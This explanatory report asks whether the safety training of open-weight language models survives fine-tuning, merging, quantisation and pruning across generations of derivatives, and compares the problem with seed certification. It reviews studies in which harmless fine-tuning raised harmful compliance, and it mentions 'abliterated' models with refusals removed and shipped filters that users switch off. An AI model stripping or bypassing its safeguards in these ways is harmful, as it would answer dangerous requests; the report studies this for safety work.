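# Tracking safety properties through generations of fine-tuned open-weight models

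## What are model derivatives, and what could they inherit?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights (its trained parameters) anyone can download, run and alter. Companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI publish open-weight language models, which other people might retrain on medical text, blend with a second model or shrink to fit on a laptop. Others can then build on the uploaded result. A derivative is a model made by changing or combining the weights of earlier models. Each step of derivation is a generation, so a fine-tune of a fine-tune is two generations from the original model. The chain or network of steps is the model's lineage. A lineage starts with the root model, which is the safety-trained model as its developer released it.

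Hugging Face, the largest public repository, listed 3,192,960 models on its *Models* catalogue page in autumn 2026. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found 750,495 derivatives with a traceable parent among the 2,556,240 models there on 3 February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the repository's own autumn figures.

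Developers train root models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence. This refusal is a safety property, a measurable behaviour or limit that the developer intended the model to have. But people often run derivatives, whose makers may never have checked for that property. Farmers face a similar problem with seed, which reaches them several generations after the breeder's own stock. Since 1958, international certification schemes have checked that the seed is still the variety on the label. Whether something similar could work for models depends first on what a derivative inherits from its parents.

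### Weights and safety training

A language model is a fixed calculation that takes in text as numbers, multiplies them by large tables of other numbers, layer after layer, and produces a probability for every fragment of text that might come next. The weights are the entries in those tables, and even a mid-sized model has billions of them. *Beyond the Binary*, a Centre for Future Generations paper (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), cautions against calling open-weight models "open source", because many releases leave out the training data or the full code. Outsiders can change models released this way freely, but they cannot rebuild them from scratch, and they usually cannot repeat the developer's safety training after making changes.

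Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the next fragment well across an enormous body of text. A model at this stage will continue almost any text, including a bomb recipe. Safety training comes afterwards. In the supervised part, the developer collects example conversations of the assistant behaving as it should, including refusing harmful requests, and trains the model to make such replies more probable. In preference training, human or automated raters pick the better of two answers to the same request. In the classic method, a second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and its scores guide further changes to the weights. Some newer methods skip the second model and adjust the weights directly from the comparisons.

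Refusal is a statistical tendency produced by this training, not a list of banned topics stored in the file. It is held in the same matrices as grammar and chemistry, so anything that changes the matrices can change it. The training also deletes little of what the model knows. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, so a model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may still hold much of the explanation.

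### What release gives up

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a company can still do after launch if it hosts its own model and customers can reach it only over the internet. The company can monitor usage, impose limits, revoke an abuser's access, update the safeguards, investigate, and ultimately discontinue the model. It can't do any of these things for a copy that someone has downloaded.

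A developer can withdraw a hosted model more completely than an open-weight one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It would not be able to do the same for everyone using its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could stop offering the file, which would make the model harder to get, but existing copies would keep working. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The framework is somewhat more credible on this point because one of the two organisations behind it, the Chinese developer Z.AI, publishes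 open-weight models itself.

Releasing a model's weights also means losing monitoring, a layer of protection separate from safety training. Hosted models commonly run behind filters that inspect requests and answers and block harmful ones. A developer can publish such filters along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone running the model can trivially switch them off. The only safeguards left are then those in the weights themselves. An open-weight model therefore depends more on safety training than a hosted one does, even though anyone who downloads the weights can edit them.

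The third loss is control over later changes. When a host repairs a flaw, every customer gets the repair. Tse and colleagues note that a repaired open-weight model helps only those who choose to adopt it. A derivative built on the flawed version keeps the flaw until someone rebuilds it on the repaired version.

Developers and users accept these losses for good reasons. DeepSeek's release of R1 let outside researchers do safety work on a system near the frontier. An organisation with sensitive data can keep an open-weight model on its own premises, and speakers of a language that commercial developers neglect can adapt a model to it. Adapting a model in this way creates a derivative, and there are several quite different ways to do it.

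### Six ways to make one model from another

**Full fine-tuning** continues training on new data and can change every weight. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, it becomes W + ΔW, where ΔW is the change made by the new training. This change is usually small. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool that compares models by their weights, draws on earlier work showing that the overall direction of a model's parameters barely shifts under either ordinary fine-tuning or preference training.

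**Adapters** get a similar effect more cheaply. The trainer freezes W and trains only a small addition to it:

W′ = W + UV

If W is a d by k matrix, U is d by r and V is r by k, where r is far smaller than d or k. The method is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, because r, the rank of the addition, is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the trainer adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapter is distributed as a small separate file. A user can remove it to restore the parent model, or permanently add UV to W, which produces a model that looks like any other fine-tune.

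**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, without further training. In the commonest setting the parents are fine-tunes of one shared base, and a widely used recipe, task arithmetic, is

W_merged = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀) + …

W₀ is the base, W₁ and W₂ are the parents, and each bracket isolates what one parent's fine-tuning added. The λ values set how much of each parent's change goes into the merge. Setting both to one half gives a plain average, and people deliberately use a negative λ to subtract a parent's training. If W₀ has no safety training and only W₁ has had any, then at λ₁ = 0.5 the merge receives half of the weight change that training produced. The formula does not show whether the merged model will keep half of W₁'s refusals, nearly all of them or hardly any.

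Other recipes trim or reconcile the added parts before summing them, and some stack layers from different models. In their network, Wei and colleagues also class Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B as a merge. It joins a Google image model to a Qwen language model, so the parents of a merge need not be related.

**Quantisation** stores the same weights less precisely. Released models commonly use 16 bits per weight, which allow 65,536 values, whereas four bits allow 16. The software divides each matrix into small blocks, records a scale for each block and rounds every weight to the nearest available value. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a roughly four-bit copy of the model Mistral-7B with its original, using a similarity score on which 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The copy scored 0.998, and an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Quantisation is meant to make the file smaller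 while keeping the model's behaviour the same, and it mostly does, but it rounds the weights that matter for refusal along with all the others.

**Pruning** sets some weights to zero or removes whole neurons or layers, often with a little fine-tuning afterward to repair the damage. To choose what to remove, people commonly run sample text through the model and measure which weights matter. If the sample contains no harmful requests, weights that matter only for refusing them may look dispensable.

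**Distillation** trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the answers of an existing model, the teacher, or the probabilities behind those answers. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design, and it uses none of the teacher's weights, so it falls outside the definition of a derivative given above. It can still end up behaving much like one. How closely it resembles the teacher depends a good deal on the questions the trainer gives the teacher. For example, a student trained only on the teacher's answers to mathematics problems has no examples of refusals to learn from.

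Full fine-tuning, merging, quantisation and pruning all change the parent model's weights. An adapter leaves those weights unchanged and adds new ones. Only distillation passes on behaviour without passing on any weights.

### Weights, behaviour and documents

A derivative can inherit three things from its parent model: the weights, the behaviour (including any safety property), and the documentation. The documentation consists of the licence, the published test results, and the model card, where the developer describes how it trained the model and what the model is for. People conflate the three when they describe a model as "based on" a safe one, but a derivative can keep any one of them while losing another.

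A derivative can inherit its parent's weights but lose its safety behaviour. Of the top 30 models on Hugging Face's trending list in autumn 2026, four had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. "Abliterated" is hobbyist slang for a model in which someone has suppressed the internal signal associated with refusing. One of the four, built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, was listed with about 1.7 million downloads. A name is only the uploader's claim, but an uploader would have little reason to make that claim about a model that still refused. Safety behaviour can also be lost by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through small, apparently harmless changes, and standard evaluations often missed the weakening.

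Distillation is the opposite case, in which a model can inherit behaviour without inheriting weights. A student trained to copy thousands of its teacher's refusals may refuse in much the same way, but comparing the two models' weights will show no connection. Bin Adil and Aamir put distillation outside the scope of their tool for this reason.

Documentation is the easiest thing to separate from a model, since it is only text beside the file. Uploaders can paste the root model's card, with test results that are accurate for the root, onto the page of a derivative that would fail the same tests. They can also upload a faithful quantised copy with no documentation. Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's parent, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the entry. Bin Adil and Aamir report an earlier measurement that more than 60% of models there document no parentage. Uploaders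 also supply the licence labels, which *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) followed from datasets through models to applications. The problem is worse in longer chains. According to *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), the intermediate changes and their metadata become obscured and hard to separate after several rounds of fine-tuning, merging or compression.

A copy without a model card isn't necessarily dangerous. It may refuse exactly as its parent does, but its user has no grounds for believing so. Even when the licence survives intact, it only binds people and doesn't change the weights. Meta's terms forbade military use, yet its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

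### An invented family

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) charted real model families across 1.86 million models. These families vary widely in size and structure, so an invented one is easier to reason about.

| Model | How it came about | Generations from A | Tested for safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Root model, safety-trained and released by its developer | 0 | Yes |
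| B | A software firm fine-tunes A on medical questions and answers | 1 | No |
| C | A hobbyist merges B with X, a model unrelated to A | 2 | No |
| D | Someone quantises C to four bits, and a health app runs it | 3 | No |

Suppose A's developer found a harmful compliance rate of 2%, meaning that A answered 2 in every 100 harmful test requests instead of refusing them. B's maker checked its medical accuracy, C's maker looked at a general leaderboard, and D's maker checked that the compressed file ran. All of them acted in good faith. X complicates the example because it shares no ancestor with A, and it got its safety training from someone else or had none. Simply averaging unrelated models tends to produce nonsense, so assume that X's matrices have the right shapes and that the hobbyist got a working model by aligning or splicing layers.

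D has been through more rounds of derivation than most models in use, though not unrealistically many. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimated that 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models with two or more rounds of derivation behind them.

A was tested, but D is the model that is deployed. Complete records would show that D's weights are C's weights, rounded, and that C's weights combine B's and X's in proportions the hobbyist could write down. But there is no known way to calculate D's harmful compliance rate from those records. D might answer 2 harmful requests in 100, or 60.

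Toh and Jain argue that a safety test examines one model, that its result does not transfer to models other people make from it, and that the deployed model differs more from the evaluated one with each generation. The first part of this argument is logically sound, since the 2% was measured on A. But their evidence comes largely from research in which people stripped out safety training, often deliberately and for a few hundred dollars, and nobody in this family set out to do that. If fine-tuning on medical text typically moved the rate by a point or two, and merging and quantisation had effects of known size, then we could estimate D's rate, with a margin of error, from A's result and an accurate record of the three steps. If the effects are large or erratic, D itself has to be tested. Experiments can also check the prediction that the gap widens with each generation.

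## How does seed certification keep a crop variety true across generations?

Seed certifiers face much the same problem as the health app running model D. They limit the number of generations between the breeder's own stock and the farmer's field, and they test the seed at several steps along the way. Farmers can do little of this alone, because wheat varieties that differ in height, yield and disease resistance can produce grains that look identical. A farmer who discovers from the growing crop that the seed was the wrong variety has already lost a season.

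### What goes wrong as seed multiplies

The breeder of a new wheat variety may start with a tonne of seed or less. If each tonne sown yields 40 tonnes, one tonne becomes 1,600 after two generations. Unwanted seed can also get mixed in during each generation.

A variety most often becomes impure through mixing with other grain. Harvesters, trailers and cleaning machines hold grain from the previous job, and grain dropped by last year's crop sprouts among this year's plants. Wheat mostly fertilises itself, but rye and maize are pollinated by wind and can receive pollen from a neighbouring field. This is harder to detect than mixing because the resulting seed grows on a normal mother plant. The difference shows only when someone sows that seed, and the new plant's offspring then vary further. Mutation also slowly introduces changes, and a new variety may still carry some hidden variation from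 the crosses that produced it.

An off-type is a plant that clearly differs from the description of its variety. Varietal purity is the share of plants that are true to the variety, and varietal identity is the more basic matter of whether the seed is that variety at all. A simple model shows how purity declines. Let P₀ be the purity of the starting stock and m the share of new off-types that each multiplication adds. If off-types reproduce as fast as the other plants, purity after n generations is

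P = P₀(1 − m)ⁿ

If seed starts at 99.9% purity and the contamination rate m is 0.2% per generation, purity is 99.7% after one generation, 99.5% after two and 97.9% after ten. Real contamination varies more from year to year, since one dirty harvester can add more than builds up over several careful seasons. Off-types that set more seed than their neighbours also become more common without any new contamination.

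### The international schemes

National certification began long before 1958. Canada was a founding member of an association of certifying agencies in 1919, according to the Canadian Seed Growers' Association. But a buyer in one country had no particular reason to trust a certificate from another. India's Ministry of Agriculture's *Handbook on OECD Varietal Certification in India* (2014) lists several pressures that led to a common system. Seed trade was growing fast, European governments were harmonising their rules, large exporters in Europe and the Americas had seed to sell, and private industry was in favour. Growers also wanted to multiply seed abroad in the off-season, because a northern company that sends seed to the southern hemisphere in autumn can have another generation by spring.

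The schemes began in 1958, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation in Paris, has managed them since 1961, according to the trade magazine Seed World. They first covered grasses and clovers. The Canadian Seed Growers' Association dates the cereal scheme to 1966 and the vegetable scheme to 1968.

The OECD now has eight seed certification schemes, each for a different group of crops. Its *Boosting Productivity and Trade Through Seed Certification* (2025) counts 64 participating countries and 75,347 listed varieties from 204 species. Members certified 880 million kilograms of seed in 2022/23, roughly a quarter of world exports of field-crop seed. Countries join voluntarily, but those that join must apply the rules in full, according to the USDA Agricultural Marketing Service's *OECD Users Guide*. Each government designates an authority to apply them, which in the United States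 is the Agricultural Marketing Service.

### Getting a variety onto the list

Before anyone can certify seed of a variety, an official body must establish that the variety is distinct, uniform and stable. Distinct means clearly different from other known varieties, uniform means that its plants resemble one another, and stable means that it keeps its traits when people multiply it. Testers grow the candidate in plots beside similar varieties, normally for at least two seasons, and score traits such as height, leaf shape and flowering date. The scores become the variety's official description. According to India's Ministry of Agriculture, the tests must also show an acceptable agronomic value in at least one country.

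The stability requirement matters most for the comparison with models. Certifiers try to preserve a variety only after tests have shown that it can be preserved. Model A's developer tested only A. To get something like a stability result, the developer would have to fine-tune A in several ordinary ways and test the resulting models.

A variety that passes goes onto a national list and can then go onto the OECD list. Every entry names a maintainer, the person or organisation responsible for keeping the variety true to type for as long as it is in use. Authorities revise the lists each year and remove varieties that no longer meet the conditions.

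The authority also keeps seed. *Regulatory Perspective of Seed Certification* (Nicault, 2026), a presentation by an OECD programme officer, lists a stock of definitive samples among the things a country needs before it can join. The definitive sample is the official seed of the variety as registered. For everyday checks, authorities compare later lots with a standard sample, which is officially held seed of the variety. When a company wants to multiply a variety abroad, the country of registration must send the foreign authority a standard sample and the official description.

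### Generations and labels

The schemes divide seed into separately labelled categories by how many generations it is from the breeder's stock. The purity figures below come from the EU's cereal rules, in *Annex II Conditions to Be Satisfied by the Seed* (2009), and apply to non-hybrid wheat, barley, oats and rice.

| Category | Purpose | Label | Minimum varietal purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-basic | Multiplies the breeder's stock, over one or more generations | White with a violet diagonal stripe | No separate figure |
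| Basic | Produces certified seed | White | 99.9% |
| Certified, first generation | Produces a farmer's crop or one more generation of seed | Blue | 99.7% |
| Certified, second generation | Produces a farmer's crop | Red | 99.0% |

The certification standard allows one off-type per thousand plants in basic seed, three in the first certified generation and ten in the second. Off-types already present would keep roughly the same share from year to year, so the rising limits leave room for new contamination. Regulators assume that each generation will lose some purity, and decide in advance how much loss to accept.

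The OECD's Rules and Regulations, which Nicault cites in a 2026 edition, set minimum purity standards. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Implementation of the OECD Seed Schemes and EU Seed Directives* (2019) explains that Canada's standards are higher for most crops, so a Canadian inspector may reject a field sown with valid OECD basic seed.

### In the field and in the bag

To produce certified seed, a grower starts with labelled seed of the right category and a field with a suitable history. Recent crops of the same species are a problem because the seed they dropped comes up among the new plants, and the two may be impossible to tell apart until late in the season. The Georgia Crop Improvement Association's *Small Grain Seed Certification Standards* (2013) also allow only one variety of each crop per farm unless the agency approves more, which leaves no second variety on the farm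 to mix in.

The field must also be isolated. A self-fertilising crop such as wheat usually needs only a strip wide enough to prevent mixing at harvest. Wind-pollinated crops need far more space. European rules require 1,000 metres between a field of basic seed for hybrid rye and any source of foreign pollen when the breeder uses male-sterile plants, which make no pollen of their own and so can be fertilised by whatever pollen blows in.

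Inspectors then walk the crop when its distinguishing traits are visible, usually around flowering or ripening. They check that it matches the variety's description and count off-types in sample areas. Growers try to pull out off-types beforehand. If too many remain, the authority can reject the crop or put it in a lower category. In Canada, the inspectors may be government employees or licensed private individuals.

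After harvest and cleaning, a sampler draws seed from the lot, and the grower or merchant closes the containers with tamper-evident seals. The official label gives the species, variety, category, country of production and a reference number that links the lot to its inspection records. Canadian exporters have to account for every label, whether used or destroyed. Seed that crosses a border after field inspection but before final certification travels under a grey label until the second country completes the process.

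If someone opens a sealed seed lot, the Canadian Food Inspection Agency requires that it be repackaged in front of an inspector. If anyone has cleaned, blended, treated or coated the seed in the meantime, the lot also needs a new sample and a new number. No comparable inspection, sampling or renumbering takes place when someone uploads an altered model to Hugging Face.

Seed rules also cover deliberate mixtures. A bag of mixed grass and clover seed carries a green label that lists every variety and its percentage by weight. This is only a partial precedent for merged models such as C. Each seed in the bag is still wholly one variety, so an inspector could in principle sort them, but no part of C is still B.

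### Control plots

For the last check, the authority sows a sample from each chosen seed lot next to the standard sample in small plots on official land, and trained assessors compare the two through the season. They look for a general mismatch, which suggests the wrong variety, and count off-types, the individual plants that don't match the variety. A lot fails on purity if the count reaches the reject number for that sample size.

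Post-control means growing a sample of seed after certification to check that the scheme works. Canada grows samples from every pre-basic and basic lot, and normally from 10% of certified lots. As of its 2019 procedure, the Canadian Food Inspection Agency was collecting samples from all exported lots except herbage mixtures. Certification does not depend on the result, because the result comes too late. A merchant sells winter wheat seed within weeks of the August harvest, and farmers sow it in October. The control plot is sown at the same time and cannot be assessed properly until the following summer, when the farmer's own crop is nearly ripe.

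The late result is still useful if the seed lot is used to produce more seed. When a grower sows basic seed to produce certified seed, the authority can sow a sample of the same basic seed in a control plot that season. Off-types appear in the plot before the daughter crop is harvested and sold, so the authority can refuse to certify that crop. Certifiers call this pre-control for the daughter crop, and the same plot can also serve as post-control for the basic lot. India's Ministry of Agriculture lists pre-control as compulsory for pre-basic and basic seed, the generations from which an error would spread furthest.

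For the last generation, post-control audits the system. A cluster of failures can point to a careless grower, a weak inspector or a cleaning plant that mixes lots, and the authority can act before the next season. The results also give a farmer evidence in a dispute with the seller. Countries that apply to join the schemes must show three years of post-control results.

Timing is much less of a problem for models. Running D through a set of harmful requests takes hours rather than a growing season, so a certifier could have the result before publication. But a failure found after publication would be harder to contain, because people can go on copying a bad derivative and building on it, whereas a farmer's bad wheat crop is over at harvest.

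### Why the cap and the living reference matter

Two of these rules do more than the others to prevent drift, and one is the limit on generations. Certified seed has to descend from authentic basic seed through a short, documented chain, and growers can't keep extending that chain by sowing their own certified harvest. Each season's supply starts again from stock that the maintainer has kept pure. Contamination in a certified lot therefore has only a generation or so to build up, and it never gets back into the stock used to produce next year's seed.

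The number of generations allowed varies. The Georgia Crop Improvement Association allows no more than two from foundation seed, the American equivalent of basic seed. European law generally allows one certified generation for rye and maize and two for wheat and barley, which makes sense because rye and maize easily pick up foreign pollen. The OECD's red label can cover generations after the second, but the Canadian Food Inspection Agency reserves it for exceptional circumstances. Pre-basic labels show how many generations remain before the first certified one.

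A tight cap on generations is expensive because the maintainer has to produce more of the purest seed. With a fortyfold yield, supplying 1,600 tonnes takes 40 tonnes of basic seed if only one further generation is allowed, but one tonne if two are. Model makers don't have this problem because copying a file adds no errors, and anyone can download A again at almost no cost as long as it is still available. D's maker built on C because C had abilities that A lacked, not because A was scarce. A cap on generations would therefore limit model makers' ability to build on each other's improvements.

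The other rule is to compare plants with a living standard sample. A written description is easy to store and send, but plants respond to weather and soil. If the description gives a height of 90 centimetres and the plants in a test plot reach only 80, they could be the wrong variety, or the spring could have been dry. If the standard sample in the next row also reached 80 centimetres, the dry spring is the more likely explanation. Growing both in the same field and season removes most of the effect of weather and soil, and the living sample also has traits that nobody thought to write down.

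A tester of models could do something similar by running A and D on the same requests with the same settings and the same grader. A published rate of 2% could be a poor baseline if a later tester used harder requests. The root model is a better reference than seed in one way, because its file does not age. Seed slowly dies in storage, and authorities have to replace it with seed from a further generation, which they need to grow beside the old sample before relying on it.

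### How often certified seed fails

According to the OECD, 2.7% of post-control tests under the schemes failed in 2023. In 0.4% of tests, the failure was on identity, so about one tested lot in 250 was the wrong variety despite being sealed and officially labelled. The other 2.3% failed on purity, meaning the lot was the right variety but contained too many off-types.

The OECD concludes from the high number of tests and low number of failures that the schemes are working well. That is a reasonable reading, since the tests cover seed that had already passed field inspection and so measure what the earlier checks missed. But the result is not quite the failure rate of the seed that farmers buy. If other countries sample as Canada does, the tests are mostly of pre-basic and basic lots, which growers produce under the closest supervision but which must also meet the strictest standards. There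 is also no comparison group of uncertified seed, so the rate can't show how much of the purity is due to certification and how much to growers who would have been careful anyway.

Small samples also make certification less reliable. The standard for basic seed allows one off-type plant per thousand, so a sample of 200 will usually contain none even if the lot is somewhat worse than it should be. Larger samples would catch more of these lots, but at a 2009 meeting of OECD seed experts, the French representative objected that examining 2,000 plants for each basic lot would be impossible, and several others agreed. Stricter standards require checking more plants, and authorities have limited land and staff.

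### DNA markers

A laboratory can compare varieties without growing them. Technicians extract DNA from seeds or seedlings and examine places where varieties are known to differ. One common kind of marker, the microsatellite, is a short sequence that repeats a variable number of times. The repeat lengths at a dozen or so places can distinguish most varieties of a crop. Results are ready in days, early enough to stop a sale if the bag contains the wrong variety.

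Purity is harder to test with DNA markers than identity. If a laboratory grinds many seeds together, one off-type seed per thousand won't show up in the averaged fingerprint, so the laboratory has to test seeds one at a time. Markers also don't correspond exactly to the legal definition of a variety, which rests mainly on visible traits. Two varieties can match at every marker tested and still differ in an important trait, and plants that look uniform can differ in their DNA. Markers are therefore strong evidence of identity but a less direct guide to how the crop will grow. Comparing the weights of two models is similarly limited as a guide to how they will behave.

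The schemes have adopted markers slowly. French experts made a proposal on them at the 2009 meeting. Nicault dates the OECD's advisory group on molecular techniques to 2022 and describes a list of methods that national authorities already use, along with work on common sets of markers. In its *Method Validation Reports on Rules Proposals* (2026), the International Seed Testing Association, which writes the standard laboratory methods, proposed adding a microsatellite test for barley varieties to its 2027 rules. For now, markers supplement the field plots.

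### What certification leaves out, and whom

The OECD standards cover varietal identity and purity and, with rare exceptions, nothing else. Many countries also require separate laboratory tests for germination, moisture and disease before seed can be sold. Certification doesn't guarantee a good harvest either. If a wheat variety is prone to rust, a fungal disease, the plants grown from properly certified seed will all be prone to it too. Certifying a model as faithful to its root would have the same limitation. If root model A answers 2% of harmful requests, a derivative that matches it perfectly will also answer 2%, and if A's developer overlooked some category of danger, the certificate won't cover that category.

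Cost is a common complaint, because a country that wants to join has to run variety trials, keep reference seed, train inspectors and maintain control plots for years before it exports a labelled bag. India, which already had an established certification system, applied in September 2007 and joined in October 2008. By 2014 it had ten state agencies carrying out the work and 109 varieties on the OECD list. Many poorer countries have far less to build on. In Seed World, a representative of the US seed industry also complains about differences between national approaches, and calls for modernisation and closer cooperation with companies so that seed arrives when growers need it.

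Defenders answer that without mutual recognition, importing countries would have to repeat the whole procedure, which would cost more in total. Authorities have also delegated some inspection, sampling and testing to private firms under official supervision. This is cheaper, but it gives some of the checking to people with a commercial interest in the result, which makes independent post-control more important.

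The objection about farmers' own varieties is harder to answer. Many small farmers save seed, exchange it with neighbours and select from mixed populations that have adapted to local conditions over generations. They often keep these populations varied on purpose, because a field of slightly different plants is less likely to fail all at once. Such populations can therefore be valuable and still fail a uniformity test. Their growers lose only the label if certification is voluntary, but may lose the right to sell the seed if it is compulsory. The EU's 1966 *Council Directive* on cereal seed made official examination the general rule for marketing it.

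Governments have responded with exceptions and lighter systems. The OECD rules allow local varieties, which authorities list by region of origin, and the EU has since eased its rules for some traditional varieties. A seed-quality manual from AfricaSeeds (2023), an intergovernmental body, covers full certification and two alternatives. Under quality declared seed, producers vouch for their own seed and the authority checks only a portion of it. Under truth in labelling, sellers choose what quality to offer but are liable if the label is false. Both alternatives cost less and admit more kinds of seed, but buyers must rely more on the seller's honesty. Neither fully answers the objection, because a farmer whose local plant population keeps changing may have no fixed variety to declare.

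## How much safety training survives one round of fine-tuning?

In the invented family, a firm made Model B by fine-tuning the root, Model A, once on medical data that contained nothing harmful. It seems reasonable to expect that B still refuses about as often as A.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, a 2023 paper by Xiangyu Qi and co-authors, reported that safety-trained models answered more harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. In much of the later work, researchers repeat this design. They measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, fine-tune it on a public set of everyday instructions and answers, and measure again. The usual training sets are Alpaca, from Stanford University, and Dolly, from the software company Databricks. A common test is HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests that Qi and co-authors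 introduced.

### Before and after in the laboratory

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this design to two safety-trained models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, training either all the weights or only an adapter. An AI judge then scored the models' answers to HEx-PHI. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25%.

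| Model and method | Harmful compliance before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU before | MMLU after 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 28.0% |
| Llama, adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% | 65.3% |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 50.6% |
| Qwen, adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% | 71.7% |

After fine-tuning on 100 everyday examples, Llama answered 75% of harmful requests, up from 6%. Dolly gave similar results. But the all-weights runs also did a lot of other damage. After 5,000 examples, Llama's MMLU score was barely better than guessing, and few people would publish a model in that state. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work attributing much of the safety loss in such experiments to harsh training settings, and these settings look harsh. Qwen's all-weights run with 100 examples is the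 hardest to dismiss, because its MMLU score fell only from 74% to 70% while harmful compliance reached 64%.

The adapter runs are probably a better guide to what a competent maker would produce, because the models' general knowledge hardly changed. With 100 examples, both models became slightly safer. With 5,000, Qwen's harmful compliance rate rose by two percentage points and Llama's by almost 39. A maker who checked only general knowledge would have seen little wrong with either model.

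Safety can also fall unevenly during a single training run. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples and scored the model's safety during training. The score fell from about 5 to below 1. Most of the change in the weights came early, when the score dropped only from 5 to 4. The rest of the drop came later, when the weights were changing more slowly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compare this to leaving a "safe basin", a region in which the weights can shift without much effect on behaviour. If that is right, two makers who use the same data but stop at different points could end up with models that differ greatly in safety. The score comes from a separate AI model and has no natural unit, so it can't be converted into a harmful compliance rate.

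*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning also made two smaller models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, less safe. The models were trained on 14,624 examples from each of the two datasets, in versions without the safety-related questions. Results also varied between test runs, which makes any single before-and-after figure less certain.

### Derivatives that people actually published

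Researchers trained all of those models for the experiment. Han and Takahashi (2026) instead tested derivatives that other people had made and uploaded. Their paper, *Safety Direction Adapter*, mainly proposes a way to repair such models, but it begins with an audit of how much safety they had lost.

Han and Takahashi started in January 2026 with four small models that had many derivatives on Hugging Face, which were Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, Google's Gemma-3-1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. Together they had 2,688 tagged fine-tunes and adapters. A keyword search for model cards that discussed training or safety left 1,298. An AI judge then recorded whether each card described the task, the method, the dataset and any safety measures or intentions. Only 147 cards described safety measures or intentions. Han and Takahashi picked a varied set by hand from the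 better-documented models and kept two of the four families for testing, which gave them seven derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B. They chose eight more derivatives of two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, in the same way.

Nineteen hand-picked models can show how much the effect of fine-tuning on safety varies, but not how common safety loss is among models on Hugging Face. This is because the selection favours documented models and deliberately includes unusual ones, such as safety classifiers and models whose makers had removed the refusals.

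Each model answered prompts from 15 public tests, five of which measure harmful compliance. The safety score is 100 minus the average harmful compliance rate on those five, so a higher score is safer. The table shows how far each derivative's score moved from its root's, in percentage points.

| Root model and its safety score | Lost more than 5 points | Moved by 5 points or less | Gained more than 5 points |
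|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 55.8 | Content-safety chat −14.2; function calling −5.7 | Code −3.1; cyber-threat assessment −2.0; refusal removal −1.9; function calling (second model) −1.1 | Step-by-step instruction following +6.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 64.0 | Competitive programming −13.5 | Data labelled harmful −2.7; safety guardrail +0.5 | Tool use +18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 64.6 | Programming puzzles −13.3 | Data labelled harmful +3.3; refusal removal +3.8 | Content-safety classifier +11.9 |
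| Qwen3.5-27B, 55.0 | Refusal removal −6.4 | Pruning and retraining for code −4.1; refusal removal (second model) −0.3; political re-alignment +1.6 | None |

Safety scores fell for 12 of the 19 derivatives and rose for seven. The average change was a drop of 1.2 points, far smaller than most of the laboratory results. All four coding models scored lower, two of them by more than 13 points.

One derivative of Qwen3-1.7B lost 13 points after one round of fine-tuning, while another gained 18. These results don't fit a fixed loss per generation, such as the contamination rate in the simple model of seed purity.

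Han and Takahashi report an average loss of 4.9 points for the Llama-3.2-1B family, but this figure mistakenly includes Meta's pretrained model, which is an ancestor of the safety-trained root, not a derivative of it. Without that model, the average loss is 3.1 points.

Even 3.1 may be too high, because two of the seven derivatives probably don't descend from the safety-trained root. Han and Takahashi measured how far one block of weights in each model differed from the root's. The pretrained model, the content-safety chat model and the code model each differed by 18.3%, while the other five derivatives differed by between 0.9% and 3.8%. The makers of the chat and code models most likely started from the pretrained version, so those models had no refusal training to lose. The other five derivatives lost 0.9 points on average. The pretrained model scored 17.5 points below the root, which is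 roughly how far the score would fall if a model lost all of its safety training. By this measure, the five derivatives kept nearly all of theirs.

### Gains, and how far to trust the scores

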